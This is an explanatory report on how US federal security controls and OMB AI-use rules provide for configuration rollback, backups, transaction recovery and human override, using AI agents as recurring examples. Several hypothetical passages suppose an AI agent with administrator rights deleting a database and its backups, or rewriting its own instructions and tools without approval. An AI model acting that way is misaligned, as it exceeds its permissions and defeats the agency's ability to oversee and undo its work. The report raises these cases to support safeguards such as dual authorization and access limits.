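# Rollback, human override and recovery in US federal security and AI-use rules

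## Which federal rules apply, and what do they mean by rollback, override and recovery?

When a computer system goes wrong, people can return it to an earlier saved state (rollback), step in and overrule it (human override) or get it working again (recovery). US federal agencies' duties to do these things come from two separate bodies of rules. One covers the security of government computer systems and rests on a catalog of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The other covers agencies' use of artificial intelligence (AI) and comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. NIST and OMB wrote their rules for other purposes, such as keeping systems running and protecting people from bad decisions, and any ability the rules provide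 to reverse automated government actions is mostly a by-product.

### How a security control becomes binding

NIST publishes a catalog of controls, which are numbered safeguards such as keeping backups or logging who changed a file. A chain of other documents makes the catalog mandatory for federal agencies. Companies and state governments can follow as much of it as they like.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires every agency to run an agency-wide information security program, with plans and procedures for keeping its systems in operation. Under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, the agency gives each system three ratings of low, moderate or high impact, for the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Integrity matters most here, because a system that wrongly alters records damages their integrity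 even if nobody steals anything. FIPS 200 uses the highest of the three ratings as the level for the whole system and sets minimum security requirements in 17 areas, including contingency planning and configuration management.

*OMB Circular A-130*, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), combines these requirements. Agencies must categorize their systems under FIPS 199, meet the FIPS 200 minimums, and start from one of three baselines, which are the default sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. These requirements also cover systems that contractors run for an agency, and the agency remains responsible for them.

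The controls are in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), last updated as Release 5.2.0 on August 27, 2025. When OMB issued its circular, SP 800-53 also contained the baselines, but NIST has since moved them to SP 800-53B. Readers must therefore check SP 800-53B to see whether a moderate-impact system needs a particular control, and SP 800-53 to see what that control requires.

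These documents bind agencies to different degrees. OMB treats the FIPS documents as mandatory. Agencies must also apply NIST's 800-series guidelines, but they have latitude in how they do so, and OMB accepts that two agencies may arrive at "different solutions that are equally acceptable and compliant." Existing systems have a year to meet new material in a NIST publication, while new systems must meet it on the day they go live.

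### How to read a control

SP 800-53 groups its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. The families that matter most for undoing things are CM (configuration management), CP (contingency planning) and SI (system and information integrity). The following control is invented, but it has the standard form:

> **ZZ-1 Earlier drafts.** Keep [Assignment: organization-defined number] earlier drafts of each public notice for [Assignment: organization-defined period].
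>
> **ZZ-1(1) Separate storage.** Store the drafts on a different system from the one that publishes the notices.

The brackets are organization-defined parameters, which are blanks that the agency fills in. An agency complies with ZZ-1 whether it fills them with "one" and "seven days" or with "twenty" and "five years." Once the agency has chosen, the values become part of the control, and assessors test the system against the completed sentence. Some real controls have a narrower kind of blank, marked "Selection," where the agency picks from a printed list.

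ZZ-1(1) is a control enhancement, an addition that strengthens the base control. An agency cannot adopt it without also adopting ZZ-1. NIST explains that the number in parentheses does not indicate an enhancement's strength or priority. Beneath each real control, NIST also prints a discussion with reasons and examples. The discussion helps readers understand the control but adds no requirements, so a safeguard that appears only there is a suggestion.

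A control can require every agency to keep earlier versions of something but leave blank how many to keep and for how long. Finding out how far back a particular system could be rolled back requires reading that system's security plan.

### Tailoring, overlays and the authorization to operate

Baselines are starting points that OMB requires agencies to adjust, a process called tailoring. An agency may find that a control does not apply to its system, substitute a compensating control for one it cannot meet, add controls from outside the baseline, and fill in any blanks the controls leave. It must justify any change to the baseline in writing, and it may not use tailoring to avoid a requirement in a statute or executive order. A control's place in a baseline is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a system has it. An agency may also have chosen to add a control that is in no baseline.

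When many systems need the same adjustments to a baseline, someone can publish them once as an overlay, a ready-made set of changes for a particular kind of system. An overlay may be stricter or looser than the baseline. NIST is developing a family of overlays for AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases, including one for a single AI agent and one for several agents working together. AI agents are systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions through software tools without continuous human direction.

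Before a system goes into operation, a senior official must grant it an authorization to operate, explicitly accepting the risk that the system poses to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the country. Only federal personnel may sign the authorization. The official relies on the security plan and the assessments of the controls, and can accept a system with known weaknesses if the remaining risk is tolerable. An authorization therefore doesn't certify that every control works.

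After first authorizing a system, agencies must monitor its controls and reauthorize it as needed, typically after a significant change. OMB defines a significant change as one likely to affect the system's security or privacy. Giving an AI agent permission to edit an existing database would seem to meet that definition, but the agency decides whether it does.

### FedRAMP, OMB memoranda and the systems outside them

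Agencies rent much of their computing from commercial cloud providers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration, reviews the security of those services once so that each agency can build on that review instead of starting its own. Its requirements bind providers that want a FedRAMP certification, which now comes in four classes, A to D. The agency that uses the service still has to accept the risk of its own use.

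OMB memoranda are instructions to the heads of executive agencies. They bind the agencies and can shape what vendors supply through contracts, but they do not directly regulate private companies. The central memorandum for AI is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB's director (Vought, 2025). It sets rules for agencies' own use of AI, with extra duties for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect things such as rights, safety or access to services.

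M-25-21 is narrower than the security rules. It applies only to the functions of a system that depend on AI, and other policies cover the rest. Its definition of AI also excludes software whose behavior follows only from rules that people wrote. If a fixed script wrongly closes a thousand case files, the security controls apply to the system it runs on, but M-25-21 does not apply to the script. If a machine-learning model closes the same files, both the security controls and M-25-21 apply.

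M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, which are, roughly, systems used in intelligence, cryptologic work, military command or weapons. An ordinary military payroll system is not one. OMB encourages agencies to apply Circular A-130 to national security systems where appropriate, but does not require it. These systems have their own baselines, set out in an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have separate policies on AI. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from M-25-21's duties for high-impact AI, even for systems that are not national security systems.

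### Two separate acceptances of risk

An agency that wants to use AI for a high-impact purpose needs two decisions. The first is the authorization to operate, which covers the information system. The second covers the AI use case, the particular job the agency wants the AI to do. For this decision, an official must sign an AI impact assessment and so accept the risk of using AI for that job. Vought states in two footnotes that this process is separate from system authorization, which AI systems still need under Circular A-130.

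Different people will often sign for a system's security risk and its AI risk. An authorizing official must be a senior manager with budgetary oversight of the system or responsibility for the operations it supports. For AI risk, OMB wants agencies to empower trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level," preferably ones accountable for the work's outcome.

A lending agency might add an applicant-ranking model to its loan database. The database may be properly authorized, with encryption, access limits and nightly backups, but that doesn't establish whether the rankings are sound enough to decide who gets a loan. Likewise, an official who accepts the risk of the rankings has not cleared the software to connect to the agency's network. The authorizing official may see backups and conclude that the agency can restore the system, while the AI official sees an appeals process and concludes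 that applicants can get mistakes corrected. With the decisions split this way, it is quite possible that nobody has checked whether backups and appeals together would undo a bad batch of decisions.

### A change of name

Some recent federal documents use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI." President Trump told agencies to make this change in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order of September 29, 2026. NIST renamed its overlay project three weeks later, which explains the title above, but left its earlier publications as they were.

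The change is in vocabulary. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the order defines Super Intelligence by pointing to an existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. In December, both terms were still appearing on department websites. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) also found that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a different statute, a 2019 defense authorization act, so calling a tool "SI" does not affect whether the memorandum covers it. The sections below use "AI."

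### Rollback, override, recovery and fail-safe

Rollback means returning software, settings or data to an earlier saved state. For example, if a phone starts crashing after an app update, its owner can roll back the app by reinstalling last month's version. Rollback works only if a copy of the earlier version still exists.

In an override, a person stops, replaces or reverses what an automated system has decided or is doing. For example, when a supermarket till charges full price for a discounted loaf, the cashier can key in the right amount. The cashier needs the authority to change the price, a button that does so, and enough attention to spot the error, but doesn't need a saved copy. The corresponding phrase in M-25-21, "human oversight, intervention, and accountability," is broader, because a person can oversee a system without being able to stop it.

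Recovery means returning a system to a known working state after a disruption, compromise or failure. Setting up a new laptop from last night's backup after coffee ruins the old one is an example. Recovery may include a rollback, but a technician can also rebuild a system from clean software. OMB requires agencies to provide for recovery and, separately, to plan manual workarounds so that work can continue in the meantime. The terms "disruption", "compromise" and "failure" suggest a system that has broken down or been breached. They don't clearly cover one that is running normally, under valid permissions, but doing the wrong thing.

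A fail-safe limits harm when a system goes wrong. M-25-21 uses the word in this sense, for a mechanism that "minimizes the risk of significant harm." An agency could therefore have an adequate fail-safe but no way to reverse what happened before it activated.

What is being reversed also matters. If a technician at a benefits agency enters the wrong income limit in an eligibility program on a Friday evening, the program could mark several hundred people ineligible over the weekend. Their payments would stop, and one of them might miss their rent.

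The income limit is a configuration, and restoring the old value takes minutes. That prevents new errors but does not correct the several hundred records, which are data. The agency could restore the records from Friday's backup, but it would lose every legitimate change since then, such as new applications and corrected addresses, unless staff could identify the bad entries and repair only those. The missed rent is an effect on a person, and restoring a backup cannot undo it. The agency has to make a new decision, pay what it owes and perhaps write to the landlord, and even that may be too late if an eviction has already gone through. NIST's controls deal with configurations and data. The closest counterpart for the person is the human review and appeal in M-25-21, which is required only for high-impact AI. It would not help this tenant, because the error came from a mistyped number in an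 ordinary program.

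## When must an agency be able to restore an earlier system configuration?

In the benefits example, a technician could correct the mistyped income limit in minutes, but only if someone still had the old value. NIST's default controls require agencies to keep earlier configurations of moderate- and high-impact systems, but not of low-impact ones. The agency chooses how many versions to keep and which kinds of change go through an approval process.

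NIST also uses "baseline" in the term "baseline configuration", which is different from a control baseline. A baseline configuration is the agency's formally reviewed and agreed description of how a particular system should be set up, including its components, network layout and operating procedures. The table shows which configuration management (CM) controls apply by default, before any tailoring.

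| Control | What the agency must do | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-2 | Document the current baseline configuration and keep it up to date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CM-2(3) | Keep earlier baseline configurations | No | Yes | Yes |
| CM-3 | Review, approve and record the types of change it has chosen to control | No | Yes | Yes |
| CM-3(1) | Use automated tools that block changes until they have approval | No | No | Yes |
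| CM-3(2) | Test changes before finalizing them | No | Yes | Yes |
| CM-4 | Analyze security and privacy effects before making a change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CM-5 | Restrict who can make changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CM-5(4) | Require two people for changes to chosen parts of the system | No | No | No |
| CM-6 | Set, document and monitor configuration settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CM-6(2) | Take chosen actions after unauthorized changes to settings | No | No | Yes |
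| CM-9 | Follow a plan that defines the system's configuration items | No | Yes | Yes |

On a low-impact system, an agency must document the current configuration, assess the effects of each change and limit who can make changes. Under these controls, it may then discard the old version. A backup may contain a copy, but backups fall under separate controls.

### How many versions to keep

CM-2(3) requires an agency to retain an organization-defined number of "previous versions of baseline configurations of the system to support rollback." In its non-binding discussion of the control, NIST lists what a retained version includes: hardware, software, firmware, configuration files, configuration records and associated documentation. A written description of an earlier configuration would leave out most of these items.

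CM-2(3) requires an agency only to retain earlier configurations. It doesn't require the agency to practice a rollback or to finish one within a set time, so an agency could comply by storing files that nobody has ever tried to reinstall.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) requires keeping at least one previous version of a system's configuration. Under the General Services Administration (GSA) *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2025), the office or contractor responsible for each system proposes a number, and the agency's chief information security officer and the authorizing official approve it. The guide's accompanying instructions mention only "the previous version." FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces the control for cloud providers but leaves the number blank.

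Keeping only one earlier version gives an agency little protection. If an agency installs a faulty update in March and an unrelated update in April, then notices the fault in May, the only earlier version it has kept is March's, which already contains the fault. This risk is greatest with errors that take a while to show, such as a scoring rule that is slightly too strict.

Keeping old software can also weaken security. Under SI-2(6), agencies remove previous versions of chosen software after installing an update. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* does not assign this control to any certification class, but an agency can still adopt it. The agency could then satisfy both controls by removing the old version from the live system and keeping a copy in storage. Restoring that copy would still bring back any vulnerability the update had fixed.

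### Which changes need approval

Staff also depend on CM-3 to know which change caused the problem. It requires the agency to review each proposed change that is "configuration-controlled," approve or reject it with security and privacy in mind, and record the decision. The agency must first "determine and document the types of changes to the system that are configuration-controlled." This leaves the choice to the agency, as NIST's bracketed blanks do, although NIST puts no brackets here. If an agency leaves a type of change off its list, CM-3 does not require it to approve or record changes of that type.

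Under CM-9, the agency also chooses which parts of the system to place under configuration management. Its configuration management plan must define these parts, called configuration items.

The U.S. Department of Education repeats the instruction to determine the types of change but doesn't name any, so the people responsible for each system decide. GSA's examples of changes that need approval are upgrades and modifications, new settings for products such as operating systems and firewalls, emergency changes, and fixes for flaws. Education also extends some change control to low-impact systems, but only for "EO-critical" software, a category from an executive order on cybersecurity.

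The two agencies also differ on how long to keep change records. Education requires at least six months, while GSA tells staff to keep them for five years, citing a National Archives schedule. Under Education's minimum, someone investigating a fault that began eight months ago might find no record of the change that caused it.

For moderate-impact systems, approval can be a procedure that someone with the right access can skip. For high-impact systems, CM-3(1) calls for automated tools that "prohibit changes to the system until designated approvals are received." GSA also applies this enhancement to its moderate-impact systems, while Education applies it only to high-impact ones.

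Several other controls make a bad change less likely. CM-3(2) requires agencies to test changes before finalizing them, and CM-4(1) adds a separate test environment for high-impact systems. CM-5 limits who can make changes. CM-5(4), dual authorization, requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to chosen components. NIST expects both to be able to judge the change and to be accountable for it. Dual authorization would be a strong check on an AI agent with administrator access, but no baseline includes it, so agencies must choose to add it.

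### Putting settings back

CM-6(2) comes closest to requiring an agency to restore a configuration. For high-impact systems, the agency must specify in advance the actions it will take "in response to unauthorized changes" to chosen settings. NIST suggests alerting staff, restoring the established settings or, in extreme cases, halting the affected processing. An agency could comply by only alerting staff. GSA goes further and requires staff to investigate how the change happened, reconfigure the system and prevent similar changes.

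CM-6(2) covers only unauthorized changes. It applies when an intruder loosens a permission, but not when an administrator, or a program with an administrator's rights, enters the wrong value through an approved process.

### What the August 2025 release added

Failed software updates are a common reason for a rollback. NIST's latest release of SP 800-53, Release 5.2.0, is about updates, but none of its three new entries requires an agency to be able to undo an update that fails. NIST issued the release in response to an executive order on cybersecurity, and Victoria Pillitteri, who led the work, described the goal as "minimizing the risk of a patch creating unintended consequences."

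SA-15(13) sets a format for security logs, which helps staff reconstruct what happened. SI-2(7), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-2(7) Root Cause Analysis*, requires the agency to find the underlying cause of a failure, develop actions to address it, carry them out and monitor whether they work. Rolling back could be one of those actions, but the text doesn't mention it.

SA-24, on designing systems for "cyber resiliency," is more closely related to recovery. NIST's discussion, included in CSF Tools' *SA-24*, lists restoring an organization's functions during and after adversity as one goal. But the agency sets its own goals, objectives, techniques, implementation approaches and design principles, so it could meet SA-24 without planning for rollback. The new entries are also optional, because NIST (2025) left the baselines unchanged.

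The release also revised some older material. SI-2 already required agencies to test updates for side effects before installing them. Its discussion, in myctrl.tools' *SI-2 Flaw Remediation*, now suggests staggered deployment, in which some machines get an update before others, so that fewer need rolling back if it fails. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016, updated since) says the only existing requirement that changed was SI-7(12), part of a control on detecting unauthorized changes to software and information. The other edits were to discussions and cross-references, which impose no duties. CM-2(3) therefore remains the main rollback provision, and its unchanged wording still lets agencies decide how many earlier configurations to keep.

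### The parts of an AI agent

NIST wrote these controls for conventional software, and they don't fit AI agents neatly. To return an agent to last month's behavior, a person might need to restore its model, system instructions (the standing text that sets the model's job and limits), list of available tools, permissions and stored memory.

NIST lists account, file and directory permissions among the configuration settings that CM-6 covers, and CM-6 applies at every impact level.

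System instructions also seem to qualify as configuration settings, which NIST defines as parameters that people can change in a system's hardware, software or firmware and that affect its security, privacy or functionality. An agent's instructions affect all three. If someone deletes the sentence "Never close a case without a supervisor's approval," the agent may start closing cases without approval, even though no program code has changed. An agency might miss this if it treats the instructions as ordinary text, especially if office staff edit them through a web form.

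An agent's tool list is partly a setting and partly a set of connections to other systems, and a baseline configuration covers connections. Under the Department of Education's standard, a change to a system's boundary that creates a new internal or external connection is a "major change" and calls for an independent risk assessment. Giving an agent a tool that reaches a second system would probably count as a major change.

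A model that the agency runs on its own servers is software, so the agency can list it in the system's inventory and keep the old model file when it installs a new one.

An agent's memory is hard to classify as configuration or data. Some agents save notes during one task and read them in later ones. A note can alter an agent's behavior much as an instruction does, which is a reason to treat memory as part of the configuration. But agents write these notes constantly, and if every note were a controlled change, someone would have to approve each one and the agent would be nearly useless. If the agency treats memory purely as data, CM-2(3) doesn't require it to keep any earlier version.

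As a compromise, CM-3 allows an agency to make the memory store a configuration item and save a copy with each baseline configuration, while leaving routine notes off its list of controlled changes. The agency could still require approval for edits to any part of the memory that works as a standing rule. The CM family does not require this approach, and NIST's draft overlays for AI may eventually give firmer guidance.

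Restoring only some of the parts may not be enough. For example, a badly worded instruction might lead an agent that screens grant applications to reject applicants who give a post office box as their address, and to save a note that post office boxes are not acceptable. If staff then restored only the old instructions, the agent would still read its note and keep rejecting these applicants. To prevent this, the agency would have to save all five parts together and record which versions ran at the same time.

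### When a vendor updates or retires the model

Many agents use a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers and is reached over a network. The agency holds a setting that names the model, not the model itself. NIST's inventory guidance counts software that other systems reach remotely as a component of the system where it is installed and managed. On that reading, a hosted model is part of the vendor's system, and the agency's duty to keep earlier versions covers little more than the model's name.

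If the vendor offers fixed versions of a model, the agency decides when to move from one to the next. It can treat the move as its own change, with an impact analysis under CM-4 beforehand and, for moderate- or high-impact systems, testing and approval. If the model name points to whatever version the vendor currently offers, the model can change without a proposal from the agency that a review board could reject. The agency can then do the CM-4 analysis "prior to change implementation" only if the vendor gives warning.

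A draft GSA contract clause for large language models, revised in June 2026, would require vendors to give advance notice of material changes, according to PubKGroup, which covers government contracting. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) described the clause as still a draft, with comments open until August 3. Notice would give an agency time to test the new model, but it would not by itself keep the old one available.

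Once a vendor retires a model, the setting that names it no longer works, so an agency may be unable to return to an earlier configuration even if it has kept every file. Where FedRAMP requires a vendor to keep previous versions, that requirement supports the vendor's own rollback and doesn't guarantee customers continued access.

Government decisions can also make a model unavailable. In early 2026 the federal government ordered all its agencies to stop using technology from the AI company Anthropic after a dispute with the Defense Department, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. An agency whose earlier configuration depended on an Anthropic model would have broken that order by rolling back. To roll back reliably, an agency would have to keep a model it can run itself or a tested configuration that uses a different vendor's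 model.

### When an agent makes the change

An agent can also change the systems it works on. Whether it needs approval under CM-3 depends on the type of change, and CM-3 makes no exception for changes made by software. Going by GSA's examples, an agent that rewrites a firewall rule or installs a software package is making a controlled change, so someone has to review the proposal first, even if the agent's account has permission to do the work. An agent that corrects an address in a case file is changing data, so CM-3 would not normally apply.

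Changes to the agent itself fall between these cases. If the agency has listed the agent's system instructions and tools as configuration items, and included changes to them in its list of controlled changes, the agent may not rewrite its instructions or add a tool without approval. If the agency hasn't done so, CM-3 doesn't prohibit these changes. The agency can still use CM-5 to deny the agent the access it would need to change its own instructions, tools and permissions. This is probably the simplest safeguard, and CM-5 applies even to low-impact systems.

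The approval process was designed for the pace at which people propose changes. The Department of Education's change board must meet at least once a month, unless its own procedures set another schedule, but an AI agent might propose 50 changes in an afternoon. An agency will be tempted to take routine changes off the controlled list, which may be sensible for some, such as adding storage space. But CM-3 then requires no record of those changes, so staff who later need to reverse one must find it in ordinary system logs. On a high-impact system, the agency can't simply rely on the agent to wait for approval, because CM-3(1) requires tools that block any change needing approval until it is approved.

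### Data stays as the old configuration left it

As in the benefits example, restoring a configuration doesn't correct data the system has already written. NIST's list of what to keep under CM-2(3) doesn't include case files, payments or decisions. The rejected grant applicants would remain rejected even after staff restored the agent's instructions and cleared its memory.

If change records show that the faulty instructions were in use from 9 a.m. on May 4 until noon on May 19, staff at least know which applications to re-examine. To correct those applications' records, they need a backup, a log of individual transactions or a new decision on each application.

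## What must be backed up, and can backups undo a wrong transaction?

To repair the rejected grant applications, staff would first look for a copy of the records from before May 4. NIST's contingency planning (CP) controls require backups of systems at every impact level, so there is a fair chance one exists. A backup usually lets an agency restore a database that a fire or an intruder has destroyed. It helps much less with a wrong change that the database accepted and saved normally, and no CP control clearly requires an agency to be able to reverse such a change.

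An agency would use CP-2 to write a recovery plan, then CP-4 to test it, CP-9 to make backups and CP-10 to get the system working again. All four controls apply at every impact level, but their enhancements do not, as the table shows. FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning (CP)* lists the enhancements by certification class, and the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Contingency Planning (CP) Standard* (2025) gives matching impact levels for the ones it adopts.

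| Enhancement | What the agency must do | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-4(4) | Fully recover the system as part of testing the plan | No | No | No |
| CP-9(1) | Test that backups are readable and intact | No | Yes | Yes |
| CP-9(2) | Restore chosen functions from a sample of backups during a test | No | No | Yes |
| CP-9(3) | Store copies of critical software in a separate facility or fire-rated container | No | No | Yes |
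| CP-9(5) | Send backups to an alternate storage site | No | No | Yes |
| CP-9(7) | Require two people to delete chosen backups | No | No | No |
| CP-9(8) | Use cryptography to protect backups from disclosure and tampering | No | Yes | Yes |
| CP-10(2) | Provide transaction recovery | No | Yes | Yes |
| CP-10(4) | Be able to restore components within a set time | No | No | Yes |
| CP-10(6) | Protect the components used for recovery | No | No | No |

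### The plan and its two time limits

Under CP-2, the agency writes a contingency plan for each system. It identifies the essential work the system supports, sets recovery objectives and priorities, and assigns people to carry out the plan. It also covers how that work continues during an outage and how the system eventually returns to full service. NIST accepts that some systems don't need to recover fully, and it suggests actions such as shutting a system down or going back to manual work.

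The recovery objectives are two time limits. The recovery point objective is the most data, measured in time, that the agency can accept losing. The recovery time objective is the longest the system may stay down. NIST lets the agency set both. At the Department of Education, the limits come from each system's contingency plan and business impact analysis, a study of the harm an outage would cause.

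Suppose an office backs up its case database every midnight. Staff start work at 8 a.m. and make 60 changes an hour. At noon a disk fails, and technicians restore the midnight copy by 4 p.m. The office has lost 12 hours of data, including 240 changes, and the system was down for four hours. That recovery would meet a recovery time objective of eight hours but not one of two hours.

A backup schedule has to allow for a failure just before the next backup. If an office backs up its data at midnight each night, a failure at 11:59 p.m. would lose almost 24 hours of data. Nightly backups can therefore support a recovery point objective of 24 hours but not one of four hours. To meet a four-hour objective, the office would need to back up at least every four hours or keep a continuous record of changes.

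Neither objective limits how long an error may go unnoticed. If someone enters a wrong figure at noon on Monday and a colleague spots it at noon on Thursday, the last clean backup is from the start of Monday. With an eight-hour working day, restoring that backup would erase about 1,680 changes to remove one. The office would still have met its 24-hour objective every day.

### Testing the plan

CP-4 requires the agency to test its plan, review the results and correct any problems. The agency chooses how often to test and which kind of test to run. NIST's suggestions range from checklists and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency, to simulations that interrupt the real system.

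The Department of Education requires a test of the plan at least once a year and after major changes. A tabletop exercise is enough for a low-impact system. For a moderate-impact system, staff may choose between a tabletop exercise and a functional one, in which they carry out parts of the plan. A high-impact system needs a full-scale exercise that includes switching to the alternate location.

Moderate- and high-impact systems there also need a yearly test of a separate disaster recovery plan. The department exempts cloud providers, shared services and systems that depend on certain rented software or platforms. An AI agent built on a rented platform could be exempt.

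CP-4(4) would go further than any of this by requiring the agency to include "a full recovery and reconstitution of the system to a known state" in its testing. No baseline includes CP-4(4), so an agency can meet its default duties without ever rebuilding a whole system from its backups. Even switching a high-impact system to another site might not show that the backups work, because the second site may already hold a live copy of the data.

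### What to back up, and for how long

NIST's *Appendix A List of Acronyms* defines a backup as "a copy of files and programs made to facilitate recovery if necessary," a definition taken from SP 800-34, the agency's guide to contingency planning. CP-9 requires copies of system-level information, user-level information and documentation. System-level information includes the operating system, applications and the system's current state. User-level information is everything else, including case files.

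The agency chooses how often to make each kind of backup, consistent with its recovery objectives. For user-level information, it also chooses which parts of the system to cover. The Department of Education covers every component inside the system's authorized boundary. It calls for incremental backups every day and a full backup every month, or another frequency that fits the recovery objectives.

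CP-9 suits an AI agent's stored memory slightly better than the configuration controls do. Memory must be either system-level or user-level information, so CP-9 can apply without the agency first deciding whether memory is configuration or data. If it is user-level information, however, CP-9 covers it only if the agency's list of components to back up includes the one that stores it.

An incremental backup contains only what has changed since the previous backup. This saves space but makes restoring slower. To restore a system to its June 20 state from a full backup made on June 1, technicians might have to load the full copy and then 19 daily increments in order. If the June 12 increment is damaged, they may be unable to restore the system to any date after June 11.

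CP-9 doesn't say how long backups must be kept. An agency could overwrite each night's copy the next night and still comply, although other records rules or its own plan may require it to keep copies longer. As with configurations, keeping only one copy gives little protection, because an error that no one notices before the next backup will be in that backup too.

For moderate- and high-impact systems, CP-9(1) requires the agency to test its backups. NIST suggests decrypting a random sample and comparing it with the information at the main site. A match shows that the backup is a faithful copy, so it also contains any errors in the original, such as a wrong benefit amount.

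Restoring from a backup is a stronger test, and CP-9(2) requires it for high-impact systems, using a sample of the backed-up information. The Department of Education extends part of this requirement to moderate-impact systems by requiring staff to practice restoring data used by "EO-critical" software.

A mirrored second system helps even less with mistakes. Under CP-9(6), which is not in any baseline, an agency can meet its backup needs with a redundant system at another location that is ready to take over without losing information. This protects well against a flood, but the mirror copies changes from the main system, so a wrong update would normally reach both within moments.

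### Who can delete the backups

CP-9 requires every agency to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its backups. For moderate- and high-impact systems, CP-9(8) adds cryptographic protection against unauthorized disclosure and changes. These measures work best against outsiders, because an administrator who manages backups may have permission to delete them.

CP-9(7) requires dual authorization, the same two-person check as in CM-5(4), before anyone can delete chosen backups. NIST suggests rotating the job so that pairs are less likely to collude. No baseline includes this enhancement.

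By default, then, an AI agent running with an administrator's permissions might be able to delete a database and all its backups without anyone else's approval. The agency can prevent this by adopting CP-9(7), or more simply by storing backups where the agent's account can't reach them.

### Returning to a known state

CP-10 requires the agency to "provide for the recovery and reconstitution of the system to a known state" after a disruption, compromise or failure, within a period the agency sets. In NIST's usage, recovery restores the organization's essential work, and reconstitution then brings the system back to full operation. Reconstitution includes checking the restored system and ending any temporary arrangements.

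NIST explains in its discussion of CP-4(4) that a known state covers hardware, programs and data, but doesn't mention whether the data is correct. Last night's database is a known state even if an agent filled it with errors yesterday afternoon, so an agency that restores it promptly could satisfy CP-10 and still have all the errors.

The enhancements don't close this gap. CP-10(4) requires high-impact systems to have a way to restore components within set times, for example by reinstalling a server from a trusted image. This restores software and settings, but the case files have to come from another source.

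### How a database abandons an unfinished transaction

CP-10(2) is the contingency control that sounds most like a way to undo a transaction. The entire requirement is to "implement transaction recovery for systems that are transaction-based." In its non-binding discussion, NIST names transaction rollback and transaction journaling as mechanisms that support this.

A transaction is a group of changes that a database treats as one unit. Suppose a benefits program pays a claimant $500 by moving money between two accounts in its database. Products differ in the details, but a typical sequence is:

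1. The program opens a transaction. It asks the database to subtract $500 from the program's account and add $500 to the claimant's.
2. The database writes each change in a journal, a running log that includes the old and new balances, before it alters the stored balances.
3. Once both changes are ready, the program tells the database to commit them. The database adds a commit entry to the journal, and the transaction is final.
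4. If the power fails before the commit entry, the database reads the journal when it restarts. It finds an unfinished transaction and puts the old balances back.

Step 4 is a transaction rollback. "Rollback" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this subject, because the database cancels an unfinished transaction and nobody has to choose an earlier saved state to restore. Without the rollback, a power cut partway through the transfer could take $500 from one account and never add it to the other. A program can also request a rollback before it commits the transaction, for example if it finds that the claimant's account is closed.

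### Why a committed mistake is different

Now suppose an AI agent enters $5,000 instead of $500. The two balances change by the same amount, and the database commits the transaction. Because the transaction is complete, the ordinary rollback command can no longer undo it. If the power fails a minute later, the database will use its journal to preserve the $5,000 payment.

The usual remedy is a new transaction that moves $4,500 back. Accountants correct ledgers the same way, adding a second entry and leaving the first one visible. This is easy for one payment, but when there are thousands, someone has to establish which were wrong and what each should have been.

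The journal can help with that if the agency still has it, but many systems discard old entries to save space. It may record the old value, the new value and the time of each change, and technicians can sometimes use it to generate the reversing transactions. It doesn't show which changes were mistakes. The agency needs a way to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's, which is simplest if the agent has its own account.

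Technicians can also combine the journal with a backup to restore the database to a chosen moment, which is called a point-in-time restore. Suppose the wrong payment went through at 10:15 a.m. in the office with nightly backups, and somebody noticed at noon. Technicians could load the midnight copy and replay the journal up to 10:14. They would lose about 105 changes, compared with 240 using the backup alone.

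Doing this on a separate copy of the database is usually better. Staff can read the correct values there and fix only the affected records in the live system, which keeps the morning's legitimate work. They still have to check for knock-on effects. If another program read the inflated balance at 11 a.m. and marked a debt as paid, correcting the balance does not reopen the debt. If the claimant has already withdrawn the $5,000, correcting the database will not recover the money.

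CP-10(2) does not clearly require any of these remedies. NIST doesn't specify how long to keep a journal, or mention point-in-time restores or reversing transactions. An agency could probably comply by using an ordinary database with its built-in crash recovery switched on.

### When an agency may drop transaction recovery

Agencies can sometimes remove even this modest requirement. The U.S. Department of Education notes that NIST's baseline document, SP 800-53B, classifies CP-10(2) as supporting only availability, which means that people can use the system when they need it. CP-9(2), CP-9(3), CP-9(5) and CP-10(4) have the same classification. If a system's availability rating is lower than its overall rating, the agency may replace these controls with their counterparts from the lower baseline, or drop them if there are none. It must first assess the risk and conclude that the change won't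 weaken protection of security-relevant information.

A database of professional licenses might be rated moderate for integrity and low for availability, because wrong entries would do serious harm but staff could manage without the system for a few days. The integrity rating puts the system in the moderate baseline, which includes transaction recovery, CP-10(2). The low baseline does not include it, so the agency could drop transaction recovery from a system whose main risk is wrong data.

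That makes sense if transaction recovery is mainly a way to restart a database cleanly after a crash, but much less sense for anyone hoping to use CP-10(2) to recover from an agent's mistakes, which are integrity problems.

### Does a wrong action count as a "disruption, compromise, or failure"?

CP-10 requires recovery after a "disruption, compromise, or failure" but doesn't define those terms. An AI agent with a valid account and permission to edit case records might put the wrong status on several hundred of them while the database works normally. Whether CP-10 requires the agency to recover from this depends on how broadly one reads the three terms.

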